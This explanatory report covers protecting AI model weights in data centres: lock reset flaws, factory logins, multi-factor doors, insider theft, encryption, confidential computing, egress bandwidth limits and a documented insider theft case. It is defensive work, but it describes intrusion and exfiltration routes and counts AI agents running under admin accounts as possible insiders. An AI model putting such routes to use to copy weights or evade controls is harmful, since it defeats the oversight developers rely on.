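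Much of his letter concerns China, whose law could oblige SECURAM to hand over codes in secret. He gives no evidence that this has happened, and the Defense Department said it did not know whether SECURAM had ever submitted a lock for approval. The problem also exists in the United States, where Sargent and Greenleaf's written policy is to comply with valid warrants, subpoenas and court orders. Private parties can request information too. The company says it has no record of which consumers own its locks and doesn't hold their individual codes, which limits what a thief could steal from it, though a list of reset codes would still be valuable.

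Mark Omo and James Rowley began studying safe locks after the American safe maker Liberty Safe gave an unlock code to the authorities in 2023. *Cash, Drugs, and Guns* (2025), the summary of a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, reports that some SECURAM locks stored their codes in the keypad on the outside of the door instead of inside the safe. Omo and Rowley could open such locks in seconds, including models that the safety organisation UL had certified as high-security.

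*Hacking Electronic Safes* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a press report on Omo and Rowley's work. Omo considered their second method more dangerous because it exploited a feature meant for locksmiths and needed no special hardware. Their tests led him to think it would open almost any lock in SECURAM's Prologic range. He and Rowley told the company in spring 2024 but stayed silent for more than a year after it threatened legal action. SECURAM planned to update its locks by the end of 2025 but not to repair those it had already sold, so owners of older locks have to replace them.

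The two researchers withheld details so that others couldn't easily copy them, which is responsible but means that outsiders have to take "almost any" on trust. There is still little reason to keep backup drives behind one of these locks when locks without reset codes exist. Wyden recommends that businesses buy locks that meet the government standard.

If several people each hold part of the backup's decryption key and keep their parts in safes of the same model, one reset method may open all the safes. Using different makes of lock is worth the inconvenience.

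### Cameras, cooling and servers

Other devices in a data centre also have management logins. A camera's login may let an intruder watch the guards or turn the camera away from a door. A login to the building controls may let an intruder shut off the cooling remotely, as in the attack on the French supermarkets.

Server management controllers are the most direct route to the weights. These small computers inside each server let staff restart it, change its settings and reinstall its software remotely, even when the main machine is off. In many designs, an intruder with the controller's login could start the server with his own software and read any unencrypted drive in it without passing through a door. Some manufacturers now give each server its own random password, usually printed on a label. This removes the shared default, but the label and any list of passwords then need protection.

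The number of devices makes occasional mistakes almost certain. Suppose a site has 200 cameras, door controllers, cooling units and other managed devices, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of still having its factory password (both figures are invented). The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\ \text{percent}$$

If all 200 devices are on one network, an intruder can get into any device whose factory password the installers forgot to change, and use it to reach the others. Putting cameras, doors, cooling and servers on separate networks limits how far the intruder can get from that one device.

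### Why nobody changes them

A factory password can go unchanged because the door system works just as well with it. The installer's job appears finished once the doors work, and keeping the password makes the next service visit easier. The building's managers and the computer department may each assume that the other looks after the system. Changes of ownership can make it even less clear who is responsible. The Enterphone MESH had belonged to two other companies, Viscount and Identiv, before Hirsch, and even Daigle needed a week to find out whom to contact.

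Door systems can keep their factory passwords even when professionals install them. Stockenreitner and Schober report that in years of security assessments they came across many dormakaba systems installed by certified companies, and every one still had its default password. All of them used older controllers, which never force the owner to change it. Newer controllers with current software require a change at the first login. The researchers don't say how many newer installations they examined, so their report doesn't show how well this requirement works. It does suggest that requiring a change is more effective than recommending one in a manual.

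Hirsch told Daigle that the operator was responsible. The company had a point, since the manual did recommend a new password and a building manager who ignores that is careless. But 43 percent of recently visible systems have the same fault, so the manufacturer should also look at its product. It can fix the problem for every future customer by blocking normal use until the password is changed, whereas each operator can fix only its own site. The installer is often the only person who knows that the password exists.

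A data centre's operator has to make sure that factory logins can't be used to break in, whoever left them in place, because it would lose the weights in a theft. It can require the installer to replace every factory login before handover and then test this itself, since a signed statement from the installer proves little. Normally only the manufacturer can remove a hard-coded account, so the operator should ask about such accounts before buying and keep the door network isolated in case the answer is wrong.

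### What British and European law requires

British rules on default passwords took effect on 29 April 2024. The law firm Wiggin says they cover consumer products that can connect to the internet or to another connected product, and that each product's default password must be unique. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, says this in effect bans universal default passwords. For the most serious breaches, the fine is £10 million or 4 percent of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to *New product security regime for smart devices*, an official guide for businesses in Northern Ireland.

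These rules would cover a smart doorbell, but probably not a door system that its maker sells only to large companies. They apply to manufacturers, importers and distributors, so they don't require a data centre to change the passwords on equipment it already has.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software for businesses as well as consumers. It requires manufacturers to deliver products with a secure default configuration, and a password shared by every unit would be unlikely to meet that requirement. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree to different terms for a tailor-made product, so a data centre ordering a custom door system should take care not to waive this protection.

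The Act's *Annex III Important Products with Digital Elements* (2024) also places access control readers, including biometric ones, in the first of two classes of important products. Manufacturers of these products may assess their own compliance only if they follow recognised standards. Otherwise, an outside body must do it. In December 2025 the EU published a fuller technical description of the category, *Annex I Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025). A controller or server program outside this category must still meet the Act's basic requirements.

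Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, but most of the other duties, including the one on default configuration, start on 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from those duties unless someone substantially modifies them. Door systems often stay in place for a decade or more, so readers and controllers bought in 2026 may still be running in the late 2030s without ever having had to meet the new standard. Until December 2027, a buyer who wants that protection has to write it into the purchase contract.

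## How should an entrance with a fingerprint reader or keypad be hardened?

Many door terminals have both a fingerprint sensor and a keypad, and one setting determines whether a user must pass one check or both. Suppose, with invented figures, that an intruder has a 10 percent chance of getting past the fingerprint reader and a 20 percent chance of knowing a valid code. If the door accepts either, he stays out only when he fails at both, so his chance of getting in is

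$$1 - (0.9 \times 0.8) = 28\ \text{percent}$$

If the door requires both, and the two failures are independent, his chance is

$$0.1 \times 0.2 = 2\ \text{percent}$$

Adding a keypad to a fingerprint reader nearly triples the intruder's chances under the first setting and cuts them to a fifth under the second.

A door that accepts either a fingerprint or a code is less secure than one that requires both, but it is more convenient for staff. If the reader wrongly rejects 5 percent of tries and staff mistype 1 percent of codes, a door that requires both rejects about 6 percent of first attempts, while a door that accepts either rejects one in 2,000. An installer who wants to avoid complaints will be tempted to choose the weaker setting.

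The 2 percent figure assumes that the checks fail independently, which is no longer true if an intruder takes over the server. In the dormakaba system that Stockenreitner and Schober examined, one server managed the cards, codes and door rights. An intruder who controls such a server can enrol himself for every check or order the lock to open. A compromised controller is just as bad, because the controller releases the lock. The table adds this risk and a third factor, a card that the intruder has a 10 percent chance of obtaining.

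| What the door requires | Server safe | 5% chance of server takeover | 1% chance of server takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint or code | 28% | 31.6% | 28.7% |
| Fingerprint and code | 2% | 6.9% | 3.0% |
| Card, fingerprint and code | 0.2% | 5.2% | 1.2% |

If an intruder has a 5 percent chance of getting in through the server, adding the card only lowers their overall chance of entry from 6.9 to 5.2 percent. Securing the server instead lowers it to 3.0 percent and requires no new equipment at the door.

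### How US federal guidance counts factors

NIST's *Guidelines for the Use of PIV Credentials in Facility Access*, published in 2018, give detailed US government guidance on combining factors at doors. They explain how to enter federal buildings with the personal identity verification (PIV) card, a common identity card that a presidential directive required federal employees and contractors to carry. The guidelines follow the 2013 edition of FIPS 201, the standard that defines the card. The standard has since changed, so buyers should check technical details against the current edition. AI companies don't have to follow the guidelines, but the method suits any building.

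The guidelines sort protected areas into three classes. Controlled areas are open to anyone in the organisation and need one authentication factor. Limited areas are open to particular groups and need two. Exclusion areas are open only to people with individual authorisation and need three. A data hall that holds model weights fits the description of an exclusion area.

A door that requires a card, a code and a fingerprint may provide only one authentication factor. Suppose the code unlocks a fingerprint template stored on the card, and the user then places a finger on the reader. If nobody is watching and the system hasn't authenticated the card, NIST counts only the fingerprint. The issuer's digital signature shows that the template is genuine, but someone could have copied it onto a fake card that accepts any code. An attendant who would notice a fake card raises the count to two. Authenticating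 the card cryptographically raises it to three, because the system can then rely on the card's confirmation that the code was correct.

Successive doors can also check different factors. If staff can reach an inner door only through an outer one that checks their cards, the inner door can check the remaining factors. NIST allows this if turnstiles or similar barriers prevent tailgating, or if the system has a record that the same person recently passed the outer door. This saves time, but the inner door's security then depends on the outer door, so for a data hall it makes most sense to split the factors between the two doors of an entry vestibule.

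Control PE-3 in SP 800-53, a federal catalogue of security controls, covers how organisations run an entrance. It requires them to verify each person's authorisation before entry, control exits, keep logs, escort visitors and keep an inventory of keys and similar devices. They must also change codes when someone who knows them leaves. PE-3 lets each organisation decide how often to do the routine checks, so one that checks its keys every five years could claim to comply.

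*Security Control Overlay of Special Publication 800-53 Revision 5* (2020), by the federal PACS Modernization Working Group, applies the catalogue to door systems. The group reports that entry systems are widely misconfigured, even those on the government's list of approved products. It gives no rate of misconfiguration, but cites *Federal Building Security* (2018) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO found that the White House budget office lacked information on agencies' progress. Lori Rectanus, who wrote the GAO report, told ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that some companies put the share of compliant federal systems below 10 percent, but that no data supported or contradicted them. Federal News Network's *GSA, White House must improve security of federal facilities* lists cost and lack of clarity among the problems at the five agencies GAO reviewed.

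Nobody knows how common the faults are, but the working group's account matches what Stockenreitner and Schober saw in dormakaba systems installed by certified companies. A buyer should treat an approved product as a good starting point and check how the installer has set it up.

### The example door

Suppose 60 people each enter a data hall four times a day. The terminal on the outside wall accepts any enrolled fingerprint or a four-digit code that everybody shares. It controls the lock directly, is on the office network and still has its factory login. The table lists the terminal's faults and their remedies.

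| Fault | What an intruder can do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Either check opens the door | Attack the weaker one | Require all the factors |
| The reader searches all 60 templates | Get in by resembling any one person | Ask for a card first |
| Everyone shares a code | Learn it from any user and leave no name in the log | Give each person a code tied to a card |
| The terminal releases the lock | Open its case and bypass the checks | Put the controller on the secure side |
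| The terminal is on the office network | Attack the door system from a desk or from the cable in the wall | Isolate the network |
| The factory login still works | Enrol himself | Replace it and test the replacement |
| Nobody notices failed attempts | Keep trying | Set lockouts and alarms |
| Former staff keep their access | Return after leaving | Remove their access at once |

### A card that answers a challenge

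Many older cards transmit only a fixed number. NIST says this provides little or no confidence in who is holding the card, because others can copy the number. A reader hidden in a briefcase can pick up a contactless card's openly readable data from at least 25 centimetres away, and researchers have reported overhearing the exchange between a card and a genuine reader from about 10 metres. One common format uses a 16-bit number, which allows 65,536 values per site. If a site has 60 valid cards, about one in 1,100 of those values would be valid, so guessing one is only slightly harder than guessing a three-digit code.

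A cryptographic card holds a secret number, called a private key, that never leaves its chip. When a technician presents the card, the controller sends it a random challenge. The card signs the challenge with the private key, and the controller checks the signature with the matching public key, which it stored when the card was registered. The controller then checks that the card is still valid and that its holder may enter. Each challenge is different, so an attacker can't open the door by replaying a recording of an earlier exchange.

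Requiring a cryptographic card along with the fingerprint stops cloned cards, such as the one Sec-Tec used, and lets the reader compare each fingerprint with one template instead of 60. The operator has to pay for new cards and usually new readers. Entry also takes slightly longer, because the card's calculation takes more time than reading a number. NIST suggests registering cards in advance and choosing elliptic-curve keys, which are generally faster than the RSA keys that the federal card also allows.

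A thief can still use a stolen card, so each of the 60 people also gets their own random code. On the federal card, the code has six to eight digits, and the card checks it and blocks itself after too many wrong tries. The server then holds no list of codes for an intruder to steal, as the dormakaba system did, and a passer-by can't lock everyone out by entering wrong codes. An observer may still learn a code, but would also need the matching card.

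The drawbacks are mainly delay and forgotten codes. If inserting the card and typing the code adds six seconds to each entry (an illustrative figure), 240 entries a day add a total of 24 minutes across all staff.

### Whether to add a fingerprint

RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a guide for developers of AI systems, recommends badge and biometric systems along with guards and surveillance. It also calls for more than one factor at critical areas, to reduce the risk from cloned badges. Each recommendation is only a line long, and the guide doesn't specify which kind of biometric reader to use. NIST's three-factor rule makes a biometric necessary for exclusion areas, but NIST warns that some fingerprint readers accept fake prints and that others leave their wiring easy to reach. It therefore calls for readers that have been proven to reject artificial fingers and have tamper-resistant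 cases.

The objections to biometrics are serious. People can't replace a leaked fingerprint as they would a card, some people have no usable prints, and a carelessly installed reader can expose the network. Staff may also dislike giving their employer data about their bodies, and European data protection law puts special restrictions on biometric data used to identify people.

These objections are strongest against a door that opens with a fingerprint alone. If the door also requires a card and a code, a copied fingerprint isn't enough to get in. An employee can share her card and code with a colleague, or a thief can steal the card and film her typing the code, but requiring her fingerprint as well makes it much harder for either of them to get in.

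Comparing fingerprints on the employee's card answers part of the privacy objection. The template never leaves the card, which reports only whether the finger matched, but the reader still handles each new scan. On-card comparison also doesn't help people whose fingerprints don't work. The feature is optional on federal cards, so a buyer has to ask for it.

A fingerprint check seems worthwhile at the data hall but hard to justify at the car park gate. Supervision is the largest added cost. A week has 168 hours, so a post staffed day and night needs at least five guards working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Several sensitive doors should therefore open off a single lobby where one guard can watch them all.

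### The cable, the controller and the network

The old terminal, on the outside wall, checked users and released the lock itself. In the new layout, the reader only passes messages to a controller inside the hall, so an intruder who opens the reader's case won't find the circuit that releases the lock. The PACS Modernization Working Group wants all the security checks done on the secure side of the door, including creating the challenge, verifying the card's answer, comparing the fingerprint, checking for revoked cards and deciding whether to open the door.

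This layout needs a two-way link between the reader and the controller. Many doors still use the Wiegand protocol, which NIST describes as very slow and one-way, so the controller can't use it to send a challenge to the card. OSDP, a newer open standard, allows two-way traffic with optional encryption. The installer must switch the encryption on and replace any default key, or someone who knows that key may be able to read the traffic. A tamper switch should alert the guards if anyone takes the reader off the wall. The cable should run only to the controller, not into the internal network, as it does at some dormakaba sites.

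Replacing cables can be expensive if it means opening walls, but recently installed systems often have cables that are good enough.

The controller and the server get their own network, separate from office computers, cameras and cooling systems. The PACS Modernization Working Group also says that an administrator's login should be at least as strong as the strongest door the system controls. For this door, that means three factors, because an intruder who got past a simple password on the server could bypass all three. Operators shouldn't be able to remotely open doors they aren't authorised to enter. These measures reduce the 5 percent server risk in the first table, but administrators can no longer manage doors from any desk, and the supplier's technicians may have to come to the site for repairs.

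### Handover

SP 800-53 requires organisations to change default credentials before first use. For this door, that covers the passwords, keys and certificates in the reader, the controller, the server and the network equipment between them. The operator should record each device's location, model and software version, who replaced its default credentials and when, and the test showing that the device now rejects the factory login. It should keep the new passwords in a separate, protected store.

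At 15 minutes per device, one technician would need 50 hours, a little more than a working week, to get through the 200 managed devices in the earlier example. The record is also useful for later checks. The PACS Modernization Working Group recommends periodically comparing the system with a documented configuration, which should reveal a replacement controller that a repair technician installed two years later with its factory settings.

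The operator shouldn't copy the list of users from the old terminal, because anyone who knew the terminal's factory login could have added themselves to it. All 60 people need to enrol again in person, with proof of identity, while someone watches them register a real finger. At ten minutes each, this takes ten hours.

### Lockouts, alarms and the log

At this door, three failed fingerprints or five wrong codes block the card until a guard has seen its holder. Ten failures within an hour across all cards also alert the guards, since an intruder might spread attempts over several stolen ones. These limits are examples, and the operator should adjust them after a few weeks of normal use.

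The PACS Modernization Working Group wants the system to log every refusal with its specific reason, and every door that someone has forced or propped open. If a door stays open for 20 seconds, a buzzer beside it can remind the person there to close it before the guards receive an alarm. All the clocks need to show the same time, or investigators may not be able to match a log entry with the camera footage.

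RAND recommends keeping camera footage and entry logs for 90 days. That is probably too short for this door's logs, because a drive stolen in January may not be missed until June. At 240 entries a day, a year's log has about 88,000 entries and is still a small file, so the operator can keep logs for years even if storing video that long costs too much. Few people should be able to read the logs, since they show who works when.

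RAND also recommends backing up logs to storage that doesn't allow changes. Investigators can then compare the backup with the server's log to find entries that an intruder altered after the backup. This comparison won't reveal a false entry that the intruder created before the backup ran.

### Leavers

When someone leaves, the administrator can cancel one card without giving the other 59 people a new code, but the cancellation may not take effect immediately. Checking with the card's issuer at every entry can be slow, so many systems keep a local list of valid cards, which NIST says they should update at least every 24 hours. A technician dismissed just after an update could still enter for most of a day. NIST therefore suggests live checks for exclusion areas and says organisations can also cancel access locally, which takes effect sooner.

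The administrator should remove the technician's rights to this door when the dismissal meeting begins and confirm that the controller has received the change. Any login the technician has to the door software should be removed at the same time, because the technician could use it to restore the card. Contractors' cards can be set to expire when their contracts end. The PACS Modernization Working Group also calls for disabling accounts that nobody has used for a set time, so staff returning from long leave will have to ask for access again.

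Safes and mechanical locks still have codes that several people know. The Department of Defense's *DoD Special Access Program (SAP) Security Manual* (2015), which covers rooms for especially sensitive programmes, forbids using the same combination throughout a facility. It also requires staff to change a combination when the lock is installed, after any suspected leak, and when someone who knows it no longer needs access, unless other controls keep that person away from the lock.

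### The fallback

A three-factor door with a weak fallback is a weak door. If an intruder has a 0.2 percent chance at the main check and a 20 percent chance of talking a guard into letting him in, and he can try both, his total chance is

$$1 - (0.998 \times 0.8) \approx 20.2\ \text{percent}$$

Forgotten cards are the easiest case to handle. The guard compares the employee's face with the photograph in the system, and her supervisor confirms that she is due at work. She then receives a temporary card that expires that evening. NIST recommends that temporary badges be smart cards that work with the same readers, so she still has to answer the challenge, enter a code and present her finger. Getting the temporary card may take ten minutes, which also encourages people to remember their own.

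For people without usable fingerprints, NIST recommends the card and code, and lets each agency decide whether to require more. This would leave a three-factor door one factor short, which the guard can make up for by comparing the person's face with the stored photograph. NIST puts little trust in visual checks of identity cards, partly because forgers can copy a card's appearance, but here the system has already authenticated the card and supplies the photograph itself. A tired guard may still accept a similar face, so a second type of biometric reader is better if several people need the fallback every day.

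Guards also need a way to open the door when the equipment breaks. Each such opening should leave a log entry with a name and a reason, and somebody else should review these entries every week.

### Power cuts and fire

A fail-secure lock with a mechanical handle on the inside is usually best for the data hall. It stays locked from the outside when the power fails, so nobody can enter by cutting the electricity, and the handle always lets people leave. A fail-safe lock needs power to stay locked, so it opens when the power fails. Local fire rules take precedence, and NIST tells organisations to deal with any danger to life before they apply its measures.

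Batteries should keep the reader, controller and lock working until the generators start. The PACS Modernization Working Group wants door equipment to keep working, without losing any records, when it loses its connection to the server. But a disconnected controller won't receive new card cancellations. If the connection is down for an hour, for example, the operator could post a guard with a current list at the door.

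Fire exits should lock again behind the last person to leave. The emergency plan should allow time for staff to queue at the vestibule after a false alarm, because guards may be tempted to hold the door open when everyone wants to return at once.

Emergency crews can't wait to be enrolled in the entry system. The Department of Defense tells its facilities to admit medical responders regardless of clearance and to escort them as far as practical. A data centre can do the same and check the racks after they leave.

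### Independent testing

The PACS Modernization Working Group noted in 2020 that the US government had no formal method for assessing door systems in operation. A data centre therefore has to write its own tests, and the testers shouldn't work for the installer. For this door, they would try the factory login, a cancelled card, a copy made from a card's readable data, and artificial fingers. They would also take the reader off the wall, prop the door open, and cut the power while someone stands by to let people out.

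Testers should include the fallback, and a few attempts aren't enough. If guards let in one impostor in five, ten independent attempts would still all fail with probability

$$0.8^{10} \approx 11\ \text{percent}$$

Thirty failed attempts would be much better evidence, since guards that careless would stop all thirty in only about one of every 800 such tests. The attempts should involve different guards and shifts, because testing the same alert guard thirty times provides little evidence about the others.

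The Department of Defense inspects its special access facilities at least every three years, sometimes without notice. Three years seems too long between checks of a door system, because software updates, repairs and staff changes can undo its settings within months. The operator can repeat the simple tests, such as trying a cancelled card or the factory login, every month and after each repair, and hire outside testers once a year.

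## What can someone already inside take, and what stops them?

Three-factor authentication and a guard at the entrance do not stop an authorised technician, administrator or contractor with a laptop who plans to steal. What each can take from the hall depends on their job, how the machines store the weights, and whether anyone is with them.

### A technician replacing a drive

A technician with a work order for one failed drive can also reach the healthy drives next to it, the cables and the servers' ports once the rack is open. She could take a working drive and report it as the failed one. One drive from a large storage system probably holds only fragments of a checkpoint, but someone who replaces drives every week could collect many fragments in a year.

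A narrow work order is an easy way to limit this. The door system can unlock one rack for one hour, and a light on the failed drive can show which one to remove. At the rack, a colleague checks the drive's serial number against the order, and the guard checks it again at the exit.

Encryption protects the weights even if both of them miss the swap. The storage system scrambles everything it writes using a key, which is a long secret number, and without the key the drive's contents look like random noise. A modern key is practically impossible to guess, so the thief has to find it, and the strength of the protection depends on where the operator keeps it.

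| Where the key is | Thief takes one drive | Thief takes the whole server |
|---|---|---|
| In the drive, with no password set | Can read it | Can read it |
| In the server | Cannot read it | Can probably read it |
| On a key server in another locked room | Cannot read it | Cannot read it once the power is off |

The mistake in the first row is easy to make because some drives encrypt their contents by default but keep the key inside. Their data sheets correctly list them as encrypted, but the drives unlock for any computer until the owner sets a password.

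In the last row, the storage server requests the key from a key server each time it starts and holds it only in memory, which loses its contents soon after the power goes off. If a thief starts the storage server somewhere else, it can't reach the key server to get the key. But no storage server can restart while the key server is down, so the operator needs at least two key servers. The operator also has to guard the backups of the keys as carefully as the weights.

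### The drive after it leaves the rack

A failed drive is hard to wipe because it may no longer accept commands, yet a specialist laboratory might still read parts of it. A draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". The level of effort matters for weights because a wipe that stops a buyer of used drives from recovering them may not stop a state's laboratory.

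If the drive was encrypted from its first day, the operator can destroy the key instead of the data. This method, called cryptographic erase, works even on a drive that no longer responds, provided the key was stored elsewhere. It fails if even one backup of the key survives. According to NIST (2025), the final guidelines of September 2025 added advice on erasing keys and on when an owner may rely on keys managed outside the drive. They now refer readers to outside standards for most other methods.

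It makes sense to destroy the encryption key for a drive that has held weights, then shred the drive on site while a witness records its serial number. Shredding gives up the resale value and usually the warranty replacement, but both are small compared with the cost of a training run.

Data can leak when nobody supervises the disposal of old hardware, as happened at the American bank Morgan Stanley. In September 2022 its wealth management arm agreed to pay a $35 million penalty to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC found failures over five years to protect the personal data of about 15 million customers (SEC, 2022). The firm had repeatedly hired a moving and storage company with no experience of destroying data to decommission thousands of hard drives and servers. The devices went to a third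 party and ended up in online auctions with unencrypted customer data still on them, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Morgan Stanley to pay $35 million to settle SEC charges*.

Nobody had to break in to get this data. If the auctioned drives had been encrypted and the keys stored separately, the buyers could not have read the data, however careless the movers were. A developer should also check serial numbers to confirm that every drive removed from its racks was destroyed in front of a witness.

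### A contractor with a laptop

A contractor repairing a network switch may bring a laptop with diagnostic software. If he plugs the laptop into the wrong port, he may reach the network that connects the servers' management controllers, the small computers that let staff restart a server or reinstall its software remotely.

Guo and Tomlinson explain that these controllers are a serious risk because they can install firmware, the built-in software that runs before everything else. Malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system and even a new drive, so the contractor could leave behind code that still works long after his visit.

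The simplest remedy is to keep the contractor's laptop out. The site can provide its own laptop, which has the necessary tools and never leaves the hall, and staff can check any files the contractor needs before passing them on. Staff should also switch off unused ports, keep the management controllers on their own network, and block unrecognised devices from that network. An escort helps only if they know what the job involves, because a guard who can't tell a switch from a server won't notice when the contractor does the wrong thing.

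If the contractor gets through anyway, a hardware root of trust can limit the damage. This component, whose own code can't be changed, verifies a server's start-up software before it runs. The operator can connect this check to the key server, so that a server with altered firmware doesn't receive the key it needs to read its drives. Any weights already in the memory of a running machine would still be exposed.

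RAND's ban on personal devices near the machines at SL4 makes sense because a memory card smaller than a thumbnail can hold a terabyte, enough for a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter. But the ban isn't enough on its own, because a search at the door will miss some cards that small. Disabling the servers' USB ports makes a smuggled card much less useful.

Device bans also inconvenience technicians, who use their phones to read manuals, photograph cabling and take calls from their children's schools. The site needs lockers, wired telephones, a camera that stays in the hall, and a procedure for hearing aids and insulin pumps. If it provides none of these, people will smuggle their phones in.

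Numbered seals on server cases and ports give some warning of tampering, as do switches that record when a case opens. Seals don't stop anyone, and a skilled intruder may be able to replace one, so their value depends on regular inspection. Checking 500 servers at 30 seconds each (invented figures) takes more than four hours. Checking 50 at random each day takes 25 minutes and finds a broken seal after ten days on average. That is soon enough to discover a planted device, though probably too late to stop a theft.

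### An administrator

An administrator can work from a desk without ever opening a rack. Her account can read the shared storage, which has every shard of every checkpoint. The storage system decrypts the files for her because she is authorised, so the encryption that stops the technician doesn't stop her. She may also be able to turn off logging or give another account her access rights.

The operator can restrict an administrator's access by splitting the work. Different people can manage the storage and the encryption keys, since neither job requires access to both. A training job can have permission to write checkpoints while no individual has standing permission to read them. A separate team should run the system that receives the logs, because an administrator who can edit the logs can hide what she did.

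Old checkpoints are the copies least likely to be missed if an administrator takes them. If each training run has its own encryption key, the developer can save the final weights under another key and then destroy the run's key. This makes every leftover copy encrypted with that key unreadable, including forgotten ones. Guo and Tomlinson also describe dynamic replay, in which the surviving machines recompute only the work that a fault destroyed instead of going back to a checkpoint. It is meant to speed up recovery, but it might also let a developer keep fewer copies.

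Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, as insiders. An agent that runs under the administrator's account can read whatever she can without passing through a door. Giving each agent its own account with narrower rights limits what it can reach and lets investigators tell whether the person or the program acted.

### Weights in use

Encrypted storage doesn't stop an intruder who can read the memory of a running machine, because the chip has to be able to read the weights there. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if the system doesn't properly clear an accelerator's memory after a job, the next customer to use it may find remnants of the previous customer's data.

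Confidential computing tries to keep the weights readable only inside a protected region of the processor. When the processor starts a job, it produces a signed statement identifying its hardware and the software it is running. The key server checks this statement and releases the key only if both are as expected. An administrator who controls the rest of the machine, including its operating system, should see only encrypted data.

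This is particularly useful to a developer that rents its computers, which would otherwise have to trust the landlord's administrators as well as its own. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way trust problem in shared data centres, where customers want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators have to protect the site from both.

Current products don't fully deliver this. *Security Architecture Overview*, part of the SL5 Task Force's draft requirements for RAND's highest security level, explains that the memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depends on a protected region in the server's main processor. If that region fails, the accelerator's protection fails too. The draft would require the accelerator to control its own memory and to re-encrypt data before the rest of the machine can access it.

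Authorised programs that are harmless alone might also send out the weights when combined. For example, one may have permission to copy data within the accelerator, and another to send results out. The draft mentions two possible remedies. The accelerator's firmware could verify the sequence of tasks, or the operator could allow only larger, pre-combined programs that someone has checked as a whole. The first has been demonstrated on research hardware. The second doesn't need the chip maker's help but may be more complicated for the developer.

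In 2025, researchers with physical access to the hardware defeated some confidential computing protections. The makers say their products were never meant to stop such attacks, and *Security Architecture Overview* notes that "commercial threat models exclude physical attacks". That exclusion is defensible for a product meant mainly to protect customers from other software and remote administrators, but it leaves out technicians and contractors, who can touch the machine. A developer therefore can't use confidential computing as a reason to relax the rules in the data hall, at least until accelerators have the built-in tamper protection that the SL5 draft calls for.

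### Limiting how fast data can leave

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. It takes advantage of the size of the weights. At one gigabit a second, the speed of a fast home connection, a 2-terabyte copy takes

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12} \times 8\ \text{bits}}{10^{9}\ \text{bits per second}} = 16{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 4.4\ \text{hours}$$

At 10 megabits a second, it takes 100 times as long, or 18.5 days. The table also includes an 8-bit copy of the same trillion-parameter model and a full training snapshot.

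| Limit | 1 terabyte (8-bit weights) | 2 terabytes (16-bit weights) | 14 terabytes (full snapshot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours | 31 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 1.9 days | 13 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 18.5 days | 130 days |

The delay is valuable only if someone is looking for the leak. Suppose the security team has a 20 percent chance of noticing it on any given day (an invented figure). Over 4.4 hours, the chance is about 4 percent. Over 18.5 days, it is

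$$1 - 0.8^{18.5} \approx 98\ \text{percent}$$

These figures slightly overstate how long a theft would take. A thief may settle for a less precise copy with 4 bits per parameter, which would take under five days to transfer at the lowest speed. Limits on separate connections also add up, so ten links of 10 megabits give the thief 100. If the limit is a setting, the administrator can change it. The SL5 draft therefore calls for a physical limit on bandwidth at the boundary of the weight enclave, its term for the isolated systems with direct access to the weights. The limit should hold even if every other measure has failed.

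Guo and Tomlinson say that some high-security AI data centres can limit the data rate at their gateways. When Anthropic announced its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, it said it had introduced preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth and expected to tighten them over time.

How much a bandwidth limit interferes with the work depends on what the machines are doing. If a token takes about four bytes, 10 megabits a second can carry roughly 310,000 tokens of text a second, enough to send about 6,000 people 50 tokens a second each, ignoring overheads. A popular chatbot needs many times that, and images and video need far more, so machines that serve the public will have looser limits than machines used only for training.

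At 10 megabits a second, a researcher who wants to take 100 gigabytes of experimental results out of the protected area would wait 22 hours, if nobody else used the link. A full snapshot for a distant backup would take more than four months at that speed. Under the SL5 draft, larger transfers have to go on encrypted physical media, so somebody has to carry drives out of the building. That is acceptable only with the separate keys and serial number checks that apply to the technician's drive.

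The limit hampers training across several sites the most. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre so they can train a model together almost in real time. *Security Architecture Overview* acknowledges that such training may be infeasible under its limit. Its only suggestion, which it labels speculative, is to carry the updates between sites on physical media once a day. A developer that needs several sites to get enough electricity is unlikely to accept this unless a government or a very serious threat forces it to.

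### What Linwei Ding took

The best-documented theft by an AI company insider was carried out by upload, without a drive or a break-in. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and had authorised access to confidential information about its AI supercomputers. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of it to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The listed topics are Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips, and they do not include model weights.

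Google had many of the protections a careful company would have. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) lists guards, cameras, badge readers, restricted floors and escorts for guests. Google also monitored some data transfers, restricted sensitive files to people who needed them, and compared where employees badged in with where they logged in.

The indictment also alleges that while Ding was in China, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to make it look as if he was at work. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the helper was an intern. A door that also required a fingerprint would have made this much harder, but it would not have stopped the uploads.

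Google noticed one set of uploads in December 2023. According to the indictment, Ding told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the more than 500 files he had uploaded earlier. He resigned on 26 December. Evidence at the trial showed that he had downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks earlier, after signing the statement. Three days after he resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. Google then locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one.

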